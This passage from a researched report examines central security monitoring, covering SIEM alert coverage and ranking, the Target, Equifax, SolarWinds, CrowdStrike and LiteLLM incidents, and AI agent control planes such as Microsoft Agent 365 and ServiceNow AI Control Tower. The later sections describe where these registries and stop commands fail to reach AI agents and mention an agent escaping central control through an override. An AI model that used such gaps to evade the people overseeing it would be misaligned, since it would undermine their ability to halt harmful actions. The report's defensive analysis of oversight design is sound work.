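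According to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025), the SIEMs already received enough data to detect more than 90% of the techniques, so lack of data was not the main obstacle. In 2022, CardinalOps found that 75% of the organizations that sent login records to their SIEM did not use those records.

Writing the missing rules would create more work for the people who read the alerts. Raising coverage from 21% to 90% means covering more than four times as many techniques. If alerts rose in proportion, the supercomputing center's 13,764 alerts a day would become about 59,000. Some of the low coverage may therefore be a sensible choice by teams that already can't keep up.

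Better-designed rules can ease this trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused much more work if they did not limit repeated alerts, did not separate successful attacks from failed ones, or matched very general signs of an attack to catch more variants. One SOC that applied the study's design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

### Ranking alerts instead of silencing them

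The best counterargument is that analysts don't need to read every alert if they can read the most important ones first. Risk-based alerting, which practitioners began promoting in 2018, scores each alert and combines the scores for each computer or user. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic might each be too minor to investigate. If all three occur on one computer in a day, they could mean that malicious software got in and is sending out data.

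Companies that tried this reported big improvements, such as an 80% reduction in alerts, but companies where it failed had little reason to publicize the fact. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran the first systematic test. They scored every alert on five things:

- the severity label on the rule that raised it
- how many other alerts were close to it in time on the same machine
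- how many different kinds of alert were among them
- how rare that kind of alert was
- how irregular its timing was

They then ranked the alerts by a weighted average of the five scores. They tested the system on eight datasets that mixed attacks with ordinary activity, and took the weights for each dataset from the other seven to avoid tuning the system on its test data.

The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The combined ranking averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity labels alone. This means it put the wrong alert first in about 8 of every 100 pairs, compared with 28 for severity labels.

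This is a large improvement, but AUROC does not account for the base rate. One dataset had 44 true alerts among 9,186. Analysts reading only the top tenth of the list would have found 43 of the true alerts with the combined ranking and about 29 with severity labels. With the combined ranking, more than 95% of the roughly 919 alerts they read would still have been false.

Ranking can still save a lot of work. In the earlier example with AI agents, reading the top tenth of 1,010 alerts would take 17 hours instead of 168. If the ranking worked as well there as it did on that dataset, about two people could find nearly everything that 21 would find.

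The most useful signal was the number of different kinds of alert on one machine within an hour, which scored 0.87 by itself. Rarity did no better than chance. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found that rare combinations of alerts made successful attacks stand out. But they had data on only three attacks, and their score rose with the number of different alerts as well as with how rare the alerts were, so variety may explain most of their result.

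The system's 0.92 average depended on using later alerts as well as earlier ones, so it typically had to wait half an hour before scoring an alert. When Uetz and colleagues allowed it to use only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75. They consider that drop manageable, but it removes most of the advantage over severity labels, which score 0.72 with no wait. Half an hour may not matter much when an intruder stays in a network for days, but an AI agent could finish several harmful tasks in that time.

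The datasets were also easier than real life in some ways. Only one came from a working company, and even there the researchers staged the attack. Four of the eight covered less than two hours. The share of true alerts ranged from 0.5% to 98% across the datasets, compared with about 0.01% at the supercomputing center.

The study assumed that every alert takes the same time to review. It also involved no analysts, so it measured the order of the alerts but not whether analysts would trust the ranking or how their behavior would change after months of using it. They might keep checking the low-ranked alerts to be safe, and lose the time the ranking was meant to save. Or they might stop looking at them altogether, which would in effect exclude those alerts from review.

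## Did central monitoring catch the serious incidents?

Security teams failed to catch serious intrusions early at the retailer Target in 2013 and the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, although both companies had bought monitoring systems. Catching the worst intrusions early would have made it acceptable to read only a fraction of the alerts. Official reports explain what went wrong in each case, and an audit of the US government's network sensors found a different weakness.

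### Target's first alert came before the data left

Thieves entered Target's network on November 12, 2013, reportedly with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By November 30 they had put software that copied card details on most of Target's cash registers. That day they also installed a program on a Target server to send the data out, and a FireEye malware detector raised an urgent alert. They updated the program twice around midnight on December 2, which set off more alerts. These dates come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses.

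Data began leaving Target's network on December 2, about two days after the first alert. Target's security team reportedly did not react to any of the alerts, and the company learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on December 12. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The detector was monitoring the right server and identified both the malicious program and the destination of the stolen data. Target's antivirus software had also flagged that server around November 28. The failure came at the next step, when someone had to read the alert and act on it.

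The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought Target's team could have taken it for a false positive if such alerts were frequent. The staff report does not give the number of other alerts that week, so it is hard to tell how much this one stood out. Knowing about the theft also makes it much easier to pick out the right alert.

FireEye's product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that feature off. Experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned it off, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net. The feature sometimes mistook legitimate data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. At another retailer, Neiman Marcus, staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a break-in because they thought the alarms were false.

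In September 2013, two months before the break-in, an assessor certified that Target met the payment card industry's security standard, which many companies bought a SIEM to satisfy. The thieves may also have used a default account from BMC's IT management software to move through the network. They made their own program look like a BMC product, which was a good disguise because administrators expect to see central management software running.

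### Equifax's monitor could not read the traffic

Equifax's monitoring raised no alert. The company had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack, but the device needed a valid digital certificate to inspect encrypted traffic. The certificate expired and nobody replaced it, so encrypted traffic passed through without inspection.

The theft began on May 13, 2017, when attackers used a known software flaw to get into the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), they then found unencrypted usernames and passwords, used them to reach 48 more databases, and ran about 9,000 queries. They sent the data out in small amounts over encrypted connections for about 76 days. The breach affected 148 million people.

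Official accounts disagree about how long the certificate had been expired. GAO wrote that it had expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a summary of a report by the committee's Republican staff, gives 19 months. The attack lasted two and a half months, so even if GAO counted to its start and the committee to its discovery, that would explain less than a third of the difference. By either account, the device could not read encrypted traffic at any point during the theft.

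According to the House Oversight Committee, Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

On July 29, an administrator doing routine checks found the problem and replaced the certificate. Inspection restarted, and the administrator noticed signs of an intrusion, such as system commands running in unusual ways. Equifax began blocking the attackers and took the website offline the next day. This is good evidence that the monitoring could work, because the attack became visible as soon as somebody repaired the device. It does not prove that a working device would have caught the attackers in May, when they had done much less.

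Until then, nothing had shown that the monitor was failing. The same was true of the IRS log servers, which went nine months without forwarding their data. A second check can help, such as an alert when the volume of inspected traffic suddenly drops, but somebody has to set up and maintain that check too.

### EINSTEIN had few signatures for common flaws

EINSTEIN is the US government's system for monitoring the internet connections of its civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had spent more than $1.2 billion on it by the end of fiscal year 2014. Its 228 sensors compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks.

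GAO's *Information Security* (2016) checked whether EINSTEIN had signatures for 489 security flaws published in 2014 in five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Internet Explorer. EINSTEIN had at least some coverage for 29 of them, or 6%. Coverage ranged from 1.2% of the flaws in one program to 80% in another. GAO reviewed signatures and did not test the sensors with attacks, so the 6% is not a measured detection rate.

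EINSTEIN did better against advanced persistent threats, the skilled and well-funded attackers who keep returning to the same target. GAO examined 12 and found reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four. DHS officials accepted the 6% figure but said that EINSTEIN was meant to stop foreign governments, and that agencies' own security products should handle the common flaws. That division is reasonable if agencies have such products, but the officials also said that some agencies lacked robust detection of their own and relied more on EINSTEIN.

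Part of the gap came from poor record-keeping. The tool DHS used to manage its signatures had no way to record which published flaw each one covered, so staff could not look up which flaws had no signature. A more basic limit is that nobody can write a signature for an attack that nobody has seen. That limit mattered in 2020, when intruders reached federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds' network management software.

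DHS's own measurements looked much better. It reported that the sensors monitored 88.5% of the internet traffic of 23 agencies, and that it notified an agency of an incident in 18 minutes on average. GAO checked the notices with five agencies. DHS had evidence of sending them 74, but they had received only 56. Of those 56, the agencies considered 31 timely and useful, and seven were false positives.

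A useful rate of 55% is far higher than the precision of most raw alerts, probably because DHS's analysts had already filtered the alerts behind it. But none of the department's measures showed whether EINSTEIN had made any agency safer, and both of its main figures could have improved without the sensors catching more attacks.

### Intruders are now found much sooner

Post-mortems mostly cover failures, so they can't show how often monitoring succeeds. The longest public record that includes successes comes from Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins and is now part of Google. Its yearly M-Trends reports give the share of victims that found the intruder themselves and the median dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before being detected.

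| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Found by the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2017 | 101 | – |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The 2011 shares come from Mandiant's *M-Trends* for that year, the medians up to 2017 from its *M-Trends 2018* (2018), and the latest figures from its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median fell by 97% over the whole period.

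The share of victims that found the intruder themselves was 37% in both 2012 and 2022, while the median time to detection fell from 243 days to 16. That share also jumped from 6% to 37% in a single year, which probably reflects a change in Mandiant's clients or how it counted cases more than a sudden improvement in monitoring.

Both victims and outsiders, such as the police, became faster at finding intruders. In 2017 the median time to detection was 57.5 days when the victim found the intruder and 186 days when an outsider did. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reported medians of 10 and 26 days for 2024. Central monitoring inside the victim's network can explain some of the victims' improvement, but little of the outsiders'.

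### Why monitoring can't take all the credit

Ransomware is one reason the median dwell time can fall without any improvement in monitoring. Criminals who use it lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, so they have to reveal themselves. In 2025 the attackers informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, and victims found 41% themselves, some perhaps because their files had stopped opening. When attackers gave notice in 2024, the median dwell time was only five days. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) attributed the drop in the overall median from 16 days to 10 in 2023 largely to ransomware's rise from 18% of incidents to 23%.

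But ransomware can't explain the whole fall in the median since 2011. In 2023 the median was 10 days, so half of all cases came to light within that time. Ransomware accounted for 23% of cases. Even if all of those came to light within 10 days, so did another 27% of cases that didn't involve ransomware, which is at least 35% of all intrusions without ransomware. In 2011 half of all cases took 416 days or more to come to light.

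Some of those other intruders, such as criminals who steal data and then threaten to publish it, may also have been easy to spot. The mix of attackers has certainly changed since Mandiant's report on 2011, which concentrated on "advanced attackers" whose targets included aerospace, defense and communications companies. The nearest equivalent today is probably espionage, which had a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025. By that measure, dwell time has fallen 71% since 2011, not 97%. The comparison is rough, because the 2011 cases also included organized criminals, but it suggests that patient intruders still have months to work before they are detected.

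But detection time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, for similar reasons. Mandiant linked the rise to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans taking remote IT jobs under false identities. This happened even though victims found 52% of intrusions themselves that year, the highest share in the table.

All of these figures describe Mandiant's clients. An organization that catches an intruder within an hour may never need to hire Mandiant, and leaving out such cases makes detection look slower than it is. Organizations that never notice the intruder are also missing, which makes detection look faster. Nobody knows which group is larger. Palo Alto Networks, a rival security company, also reports a fall in its median, from 26.5 days in 2021 to seven in 2024, so the recent decline is not limited to Mandiant's figures.

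### Nobody has isolated the effect of a SIEM or a SOC

The best evidence would come from comparing similar organizations with and without a SIEM or a SOC. No known study does this well enough to isolate the effect of either one. Organizations that buy them tend to differ from those that don't in size, wealth and how often criminals target them, and companies are unlikely to let researchers randomly assign who gets one.

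Counting incidents would not answer the question either, because better monitoring can make an organization's record look worse, as the new scanning tool did at the IRS. Suppose two companies each have ten intrusions in a year. One has a SOC that finds eight, and the other has no SOC and finds two. A survey would show four times as many incidents at the company with the SOC, even if it suffered less harm.

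Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) gives figures from the security company Sophos that come closest to a comparison. Sophos continuously monitors some customers' networks and responds to threats there. Other organizations call it only when they need help with an incident.

| | Already monitored by Sophos | Called Sophos for an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 3 days | 4 days |
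| Other intrusions | 1 day | 11.5 days |

As one would expect if monitoring works, it made little difference in detecting ransomware, which victims notice anyway, but a large difference in detecting less obvious intrusions.

However, the two groups may not be comparable. A team that is always watching will record small intrusions that it stops quickly, whereas other organizations may call for help only when an intrusion has become serious. Some of those callers probably had their own SIEM or even SOC, so the figures don't compare monitoring with no monitoring. Sophos also sells the monitoring service. The gap between one day and 11.5 days is large enough that monitoring probably explains some of it, but the figures don't show how much.

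### Finding an intruder in time to matter

Monitoring probably helps organizations find intruders sooner, especially quiet ones, but whether it reduces the harm depends on how quickly the intruder works. Google Cloud (2024) reports that Mandiant's testers, whom companies hire to attack their networks, need five to seven days on average to reach their goal. The median dwell time that year was 10 days, the lowest in the table. If a skilled attacker worked as fast as the testers, a typical victim would learn of the break-in several days after the attacker had finished.

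Some stages of an attack have become much faster. Many criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which steals the data or locks the files. The median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may still take days to do any damage, but analysts now have almost no time to deal with a minor infection before someone more dangerous has access.

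At the other extreme, intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days. They put it on equipment such as VPN devices, which often can't run security software and may send no useful logs to the center. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder, the record of how it got in was gone.

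Good logs also help investigators work out what attackers did, a benefit that dwell time does not measure. Equifax's attackers had not erased the logs, so investigators could reconstruct the attackers' commands and determine which data they had taken. A company without such records may have to assume that all its customers' data was stolen and notify every customer.

Preventive measures might have stopped both thefts without anyone reading an alert. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff suggested that Target could have allowed uploads only to approved servers, which would have blocked the transfers to a server in Russia. But prevention can fail too. Equifax's staff received a warning about the software flaw in March 2017 and circulated it, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the website never got it. A scan a week later missed the flaw.

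If an AI agent completes a harmful task in ten minutes, even a monitor as fast as the one-day median in Sophos's figures would be about 24 hours too late to stop it. The monitor's record could still help people repair the damage.

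## Could the center act as well as watch, and what did that power risk?

To stop a harmful task that takes ten minutes, a central system has to act as well as report. Organizations have widely used central systems to monitor computer network equipment, but much less to change it. When central systems could make changes, their faults sometimes spread to everything they managed.

### Operators used SNMP to watch, not to configure

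In June 2002 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that guides the internet's technical development, held a workshop for network operators and the engineers who design management protocols. Operators had been complaining that new standards did not meet their needs, especially for configuring equipment. *Overview of the 2002 IAB Network Management Workshop* (Schoenwaelder, 2003) reports that participants agreed that SNMP worked reasonably well for monitoring and that most network devices supported the basic readings. They also agreed that operators did not widely use it to configure devices.

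One reason was that SNMP's standard tables had gaps, which vendors sometimes took years to fill with tables of their own. Until then, staff had to use the command line, where they typed instructions to a device as text. Since they needed the command line anyway, they had little reason to configure anything through SNMP.

SNMP also made it hard to change a device safely. A single change could require a series of requests, and if one failed, the software had to work out how to return the device to a consistent state. Operators couldn't easily save a device's configuration and reload it later, as they could by replaying a text file of typed commands. SNMP access sometimes crashed a device or returned wrong data, as Haverty had seen at Oracle.

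There were exceptions, such as cable modems. SNMP also worked reasonably well for small devices with few settings whose vendor supplied the management software. Central commands are probably easiest when the devices are simple and similar, unlike those in the mixed networks that frameworks were meant to manage.

The operators drew up 14 requirements, starting with ease of use. They wanted to configure a network as a whole, make one change across several devices as a single transaction, and save and restore configurations. Each user was to have only the access needed for a task. They also wanted to be able to send a configuration to a device and activate it later, so that staff could deliver new settings to 500 routers during the day, activate them at night, and return to the old ones if something broke.

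### NETCONF made central changes safer

The workshop led the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, to develop NETCONF and YANG. NETCONF is a protocol designed for configuration, and YANG is a language for describing a device's settings and data.

Suppose a company has to change a routing setting on ten devices. A central controller opens a NETCONF session with each one, sends the new settings and tells all ten to adopt them. With a feature called confirmed commit, each device returns to its old settings unless the controller confirms the change within a set time. If the change accidentally cuts a device off from the controller, no confirmation can arrive, so the device reverts the change on its own.

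In *An Update of Operators Requirements on Network Management Protocols and Modelling*, Boucadair, Contreras and colleagues (2026) checked the status of the 14 requirements. Seven now have a standard solution, and four depend on the product or on how an operator uses it. The other three, including ease of use, remain at least partly unmet.

Operators do not necessarily use a standard solution once it exists. *Report from the IAB Workshop on the Next Era of Network Management*, by Hardaker and Dhody, describes a second workshop that the Board held in December 2024. Participants concluded that operators still used SNMP extensively for monitoring and that many networks still relied heavily on the command line for configuration. NETCONF and YANG did not cover all the functions of many devices, which was also the complaint about SNMP in 2002. Participants considered this approach generally successful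 where operators had managed to adopt it.

In the workshop's survey, NETCONF was the preferred configuration protocol, but the most popular configuration tools were the command line and Ansible, a program that applies prepared lists of changes to many machines. Ansible also controls machines centrally, so operators had not rejected central control. Many preferred to build the automation themselves. In Grundemann's (2023) survey of 78 people, 90% used homemade tools, and the median respondent had automated 40% of the network. People who answer a survey about automation are probably keener on it than most, so the typical network may be less automated.

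The drafts that revisit the 2002 workshop describe what still hinders operators. In October 2025, Boucadair and colleagues (2025) wrote that vendors' own YANG descriptions, or even the command line, were still the norm in many operations, partly because of old equipment. The IETF had also published some standards with no known implementations. In the May 2026 version, Boucadair and colleagues (2026) counted 13,661 proprietary YANG modules and 991 standard ones, a ratio of almost 14 to 1. This suggests that a center managing several brands still needs plenty of translation, though the ratio doesn't measure use. Standards also arrive late. The IETF published one routing extension in December 2019 and the matching YANG description about five years later.

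NETCONF and YANG turned out to be better at changing devices than at watching them, so a center that relies on them can send a command more easily than it can find out what the command did. A group of operators surveyed for the drafts all said that it took days or weeks to make newly requested YANG data available. At the 2024 workshop, a speaker from Deutsche Telekom said that YANG worked well for setting up services but fell short on the data needed to check the result.

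### A false alarm costs more when the center can act

If an alert goes to a person, a false one wastes perhaps ten minutes. If the same alert automatically shuts down a server, a false one causes an outage. An automatic response is worth having only if:

precision × harm prevented > (1 − precision) × cost of a wrongful stop

In the earlier example of a company with a million AI agent actions a day, precision was about 1%. At that level, stopping flagged actions is worthwhile only if a correct stop prevents more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one causes. At 50% precision, it only has to prevent more harm than a wrongful one causes. Delaying an email by a minute can therefore be justified even with a poor detector, because a wrongful delay does almost no harm, but stopping a factory may not be justified even with a good one.

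The formula leaves out who bears each kind of loss. People blame the security team when an attack succeeds, but the sales department loses the day's revenue if the center shuts down an online shop by mistake. That department has a reason to keep its server out of the center's control, even if automatic responses would benefit the company overall. It also knows better than the center which odd-looking activity is normal. Target and most of FireEye's other customers had turned off automatic deletion because it sometimes removed legitimate data.

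Security teams do automate some narrower actions. Automatic blocking at the supercomputing center in Illinois handled nearly half of its alerts and left the rest to analysts. If the system blocked the wrong source, somebody could lift the block. Security software on individual computers can also act by itself. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company's software can observe, detect or prevent malicious activity, depending on the customer's policy.

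These examples don't show how many SOCs automate each kind of action, but they fit the formula, since each action affects one source or one machine. Network staff had similar preferences. When Grundemann asked what should be automated, setting up services scored 59%. Traffic engineering, which means choosing the routes that traffic takes, scored 39%, and a bad route can disrupt many customers at once.

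People still tend to make the larger decisions. On December 13, 2020, CISA wanted every federal civilian agency to stop using a network management product that intruders were exploiting, but it could not shut the product off itself. As CISA (2020) announced, it issued an emergency directive that required each agency's staff to disconnect the product or power it down.

### SolarWinds sent an intruder's code to its customers

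The product was Orion, made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Federal agencies widely used it to monitor network activity and manage network devices, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds' network in 2019. The service first inserted test code into Orion, then from February 2020 added hidden code that could give it remote access to customers' computers. SolarWinds unknowingly distributed that hidden code in its regular updates.

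SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The intruders exploited only a smaller group of valuable targets, including several federal agencies, mainly for espionage.

Many of these customers had bought Orion to learn about trouble on their networks. But the discovery came from the security company FireEye, which detected intruders in its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the intruders began adding the hidden code. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* described disconnecting the affected devices as the only known remedy at the time. Agencies that did so presumably saw less of their networks just when they had to search for intruders.

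Giving Orion less power would have limited the damage but not eliminated it. Even a read-only system needs access to the devices it reads from, and its map of the network is useful to an intruder. If the system can also change those devices, an intruder who controls it can change them too. Customers had good reason to trust the updates, since they came from the real vendor through the normal channel.

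### CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without an attacker

CrowdStrike's Falcon uses a sensor, a kind of management agent, on each customer's machine. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious programs and start working before most other software has loaded. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows sensors new instructions for detecting possible attacks, and one of them crashed the machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It attributed the broad disruption to the kinds of enterprises that used CrowdStrike.

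CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the 21 inputs listed in the definition for this type of instruction and the 20 that the sensor supplied. Earlier instructions accepted any value for the 21st input, so the problem stayed hidden through testing and several successful releases. One of the new instructions required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because the checker, too, was designed for 21 inputs.

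Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. A machine that keeps crashing as it starts may not run long enough to receive a correction, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online, and the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation.

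CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor gradually, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not use these precautions for its rapid updates, which it classed as configuration data instead of code. Computers kept on an older version could still have crashed, because the fault affected every version since February.

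Companies could make the same mistake with AI agents by treating a new policy rule in an agent control plane as a minor settings change. A faulty rule could stop thousands of agents at once, so companies would have to test each rule as carefully as new software.

### An AI gateway has had a compromise of its own

An AI gateway is a service that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, lets developers reach hundreds of models through one interface. A gateway is a convenient place to apply policy, but it also usually holds the keys to the services behind it.

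On March 24, 2026, two compromised versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public library where developers download Python software. They contained code that could steal secrets and maintain access to the machine, according to a British health service alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026). In *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's developers said they believed the compromise came through Trivy, a security scanner used in building their software.

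The two accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM wrote that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but the alert lists the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after they appeared at 10:39. Neither period shows how many companies downloaded them or lost secrets.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected, because it specified exact versions of the software it depended on and so did not automatically pick up the new ones. The drawback is that a customer who locks versions this way also has to install security fixes deliberately.

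The LiteLLM incident resembles SolarWinds on a smaller confirmed scale, because attackers used the distribution of a central product to reach its users. It shows that a product for connecting and controlling AI models can give attackers a way into the organizations that install it. It was not an outage like CrowdStrike's, and nothing confirmed so far suggests that the attackers used LiteLLM to give orders to AI agents.

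### Why shared failures are worse

A center needs power to stop harm, but that power can also spread the center's own faults. Suppose a company has ten divisions, each with its own management tool that has a 2% chance of causing an outage in a given year. On average, the company has 0.2 divisional outages a year. If all ten divisions share one tool with the same 2% chance, the average is still 0.2, but the chance that they all fail together rises from practically zero to 2%.

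Ten simultaneous outages would usually do more damage than ten separate ones, because no unaffected division can take over the work and the repair staff have to fix every division at once. This comparison assumes the shared tool fails as often as each separate one. A good central team could make it more reliable, and if it cut the risk to 0.2%, the company might reasonably accept the danger of a shared failure. The IRS had a smaller version of this problem in 2004, when an error in its own software distribution helped the Sasser worm spread.

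A designer also has to decide what happens when the center stops working. Equifax's inspection device let encrypted traffic through uninspected after its certificate expired, so business continued and nobody noticed the gap. Engineers call this failing open. A control plane that fails closed would refuse every action it could not check. This would keep AI agents from acting unsupervised, but any fault in the control plane would stop them all. As a compromise, the control plane could fail closed for payments and deletions and open for harmless searches, as long as somebody had sorted the actions correctly beforehand.

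### What the remedies give up

After the crash, CrowdStrike added staged rollout to its rapid updates. It now sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for trouble, and then sends it to a larger group or withdraws it. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed in July 2024, and CrowdStrike had noticed the problem before going further, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

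Staged rollout delays protection for some customers. With four groups and a six-hour wait after each of the first three, the last group would get a new detection rule 18 hours after the first, and an attacker could use that time. Staging helps only with faults that show up quickly. It would probably not have caught the SolarWinds code, which stayed hidden for months and was designed not to disrupt anything.

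CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive these updates. A hospital, for instance, can use this control to keep an untested update away from its operating rooms. But local control also weakens coverage, because some owners will postpone an urgent update for too long or refuse it. And if every customer waits for others to try an update first, no one learns whether it is faulty. The person responsible for an AI agent might need an override too, but the agent must not be able to use it, or it could escape the center's control.

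Separate permissions limit what one fault or one stolen password can do. The operators at the 2002 workshop wanted this kind of limit, with each user having only the minimum access for a task. In an agent control plane, the part that reads records could be barred from changing anything, and the part that stops AI agents could be barred from giving them new instructions. An intruder who took over the part that stops agents could then cause an outage but could not instruct the agents to steal data.

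Dividing these powers would leave the company with more accounts to manage and slower responses. When the monitoring part detects a harmful action, it has to send a stop request to another part, and that request can fail or wait for approval. Even with a direct route to the machines, Tivoli could not deliver about a quarter of the IRS's software packages. An urgent stop can fail at each added step, so an organization that divides these powers should regularly test whether a stop still arrives in time.

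## How many of its AI agents can an organization see and stop today?

A central system can stop an AI agent only if the agent is on its list and the system has a working way to act on it. Documentation for two large vendors' products suggests that whether these conditions are met depends heavily on whose tools people used to build the agent.

### Which AI agents join the list automatically

Microsoft promised that Agent 365, its control plane for AI agents, would let IT managers track "every agent being used, built, or brought into the organization" when it announced the product (Microsoft, 2025). It released Agent 365 for general availability to commercial customers in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

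Agent 365 comes close to that promise for AI agents built with Microsoft's own tools. Microsoft says an agent appears in the registry as soon as somebody creates it in Copilot Studio, which office staff can use without much programming, or in Foundry, the company's platform for software developers. This is an improvement on the IRS's Tivoli installation, which could not reach a computer until somebody had set up a management agent on it.

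Microsoft warns that the list may omit some older "agent identity blueprints", the templates from which AI agents get their identities, until someone registers them. Viewing the list requires no special license, but applying controls such as access rules does, so a company may be able to see AI agents that it isn't licensed to control.

Adding AI agents from other companies' platforms to Microsoft's registry takes manual work. Microsoft's instructions for a feature called registry sync cover platforms from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks. An administrator has to connect each platform using credentials with the right permissions, then press a button to copy its AI agents into the registry. An AI agent created on Amazon's platform after the last sync stays off the list until an administrator presses the button again. The instructions date from the feature's preview and say that scheduled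 syncs will come in a later release. Microsoft (2026) planned the full release of registry sync for July.

ServiceNow, whose software many large organizations use to run IT support, sells a similar product called AI Control Tower. ServiceNow's *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* (2026), which uses the product's newer name, describes three ways that agents and the servers they use get onto the list. AI agents built on ServiceNow's own platform are added automatically. Agents on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds are added only after staff set up a connection. MCP servers give AI agents access to tools, and staff register them one at a time through an approval process.

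A guide by Snyder explains that ServiceNow stores all this in its CMDB, so an AI agent gets a record alongside the company's servers and applications. According to ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI discovery*, the product identifies each item by the unique ID its original platform gave it. That should prevent some of the mismatches the IRS had when it compared computers by name. But this method doesn't match an AI agent's ID on Amazon's cloud with the account the same agent uses to log in elsewhere.

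SC Media reported that ServiceNow has also added 30 connectors for the big cloud companies and business software from SAP, Oracle and Workday. Each one extends the product's reach, but someone has to maintain it.

### What "stop" does in each product

According to *Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), a blog guide to the product, Agent 365's Block command stops everyone in the organization from installing or using an AI agent and removes it for people who had already installed it. For an agent made in Copilot Studio, the block covers Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Teams, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 programs, but for one made in Foundry or SharePoint, it affects only whether the agent is available in Copilot Chat.

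Suppose developers use Foundry to build an AI agent that handles refunds on the company's public website. The agent appears on the central list as soon as they create it. If it starts refunding the wrong customers, an administrator can press Block, which removes it from employees' chat windows. But it could keep issuing refunds on the website until someone shuts it off in Foundry or withdraws its access to the payment system.

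All the effects in the guide concern who can use an AI agent, and none is a command to halt a task already under way.

Microsoft said in May 2026 that customers would "soon" be able to use Agent 365 to start, stop and delete AI agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to *Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available expands capabilities and integrations*, a copy of the announcement published by its partner WWT. The credentials requested for registry sync already include permission to delete agents on both platforms. Deleting an AI agent stops it, but an administrator who only suspects a fault may hesitate to do so. Centralizing such power also creates a risk, because an intruder who obtained the credentials could delete a company's AI agents on another vendor's cloud.

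In its overview, ServiceNow tells staff to deal with a badly performing AI agent by changing its configuration, prompts or tools. The overview describes reviews of agents' identities and access but lists no command for halting an agent. Withdrawing an agent's access may have much the same effect. ServiceNow also has a gateway for registered MCP servers, and a gateway can be a chokepoint for any agent that needs the tools behind it.

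| | Microsoft Agent 365 | ServiceNow AI Control Tower |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents built with the vendor's own tools | Listed on creation, with some exceptions | Listed automatically |
| AI agents on a supported outside platform | Listed after an administrator connects it and runs a sync | Listed after staff connect it |
| AI agents on other platforms | Registry sync does not find them | The cloud connections do not find them |
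| Ways to stop one | Block, which does little to Foundry and SharePoint agents | Change its settings or tools, or withdraw its access |

A registry gives an organization much more control if AI agents can't run without being on it. On May 1, 2026, Microsoft told customers it was replacing an older way of registering AI agents. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned that any agents not registered again by June 15 would stop working. A rule like that keeps the registry complete for the agents it covers, because people who depend on an unregistered agent soon notice that it has stopped. But it also stops useful agents whose owners missed the notice, and customers had only about six weeks to act.

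### How AI agents stay off the list

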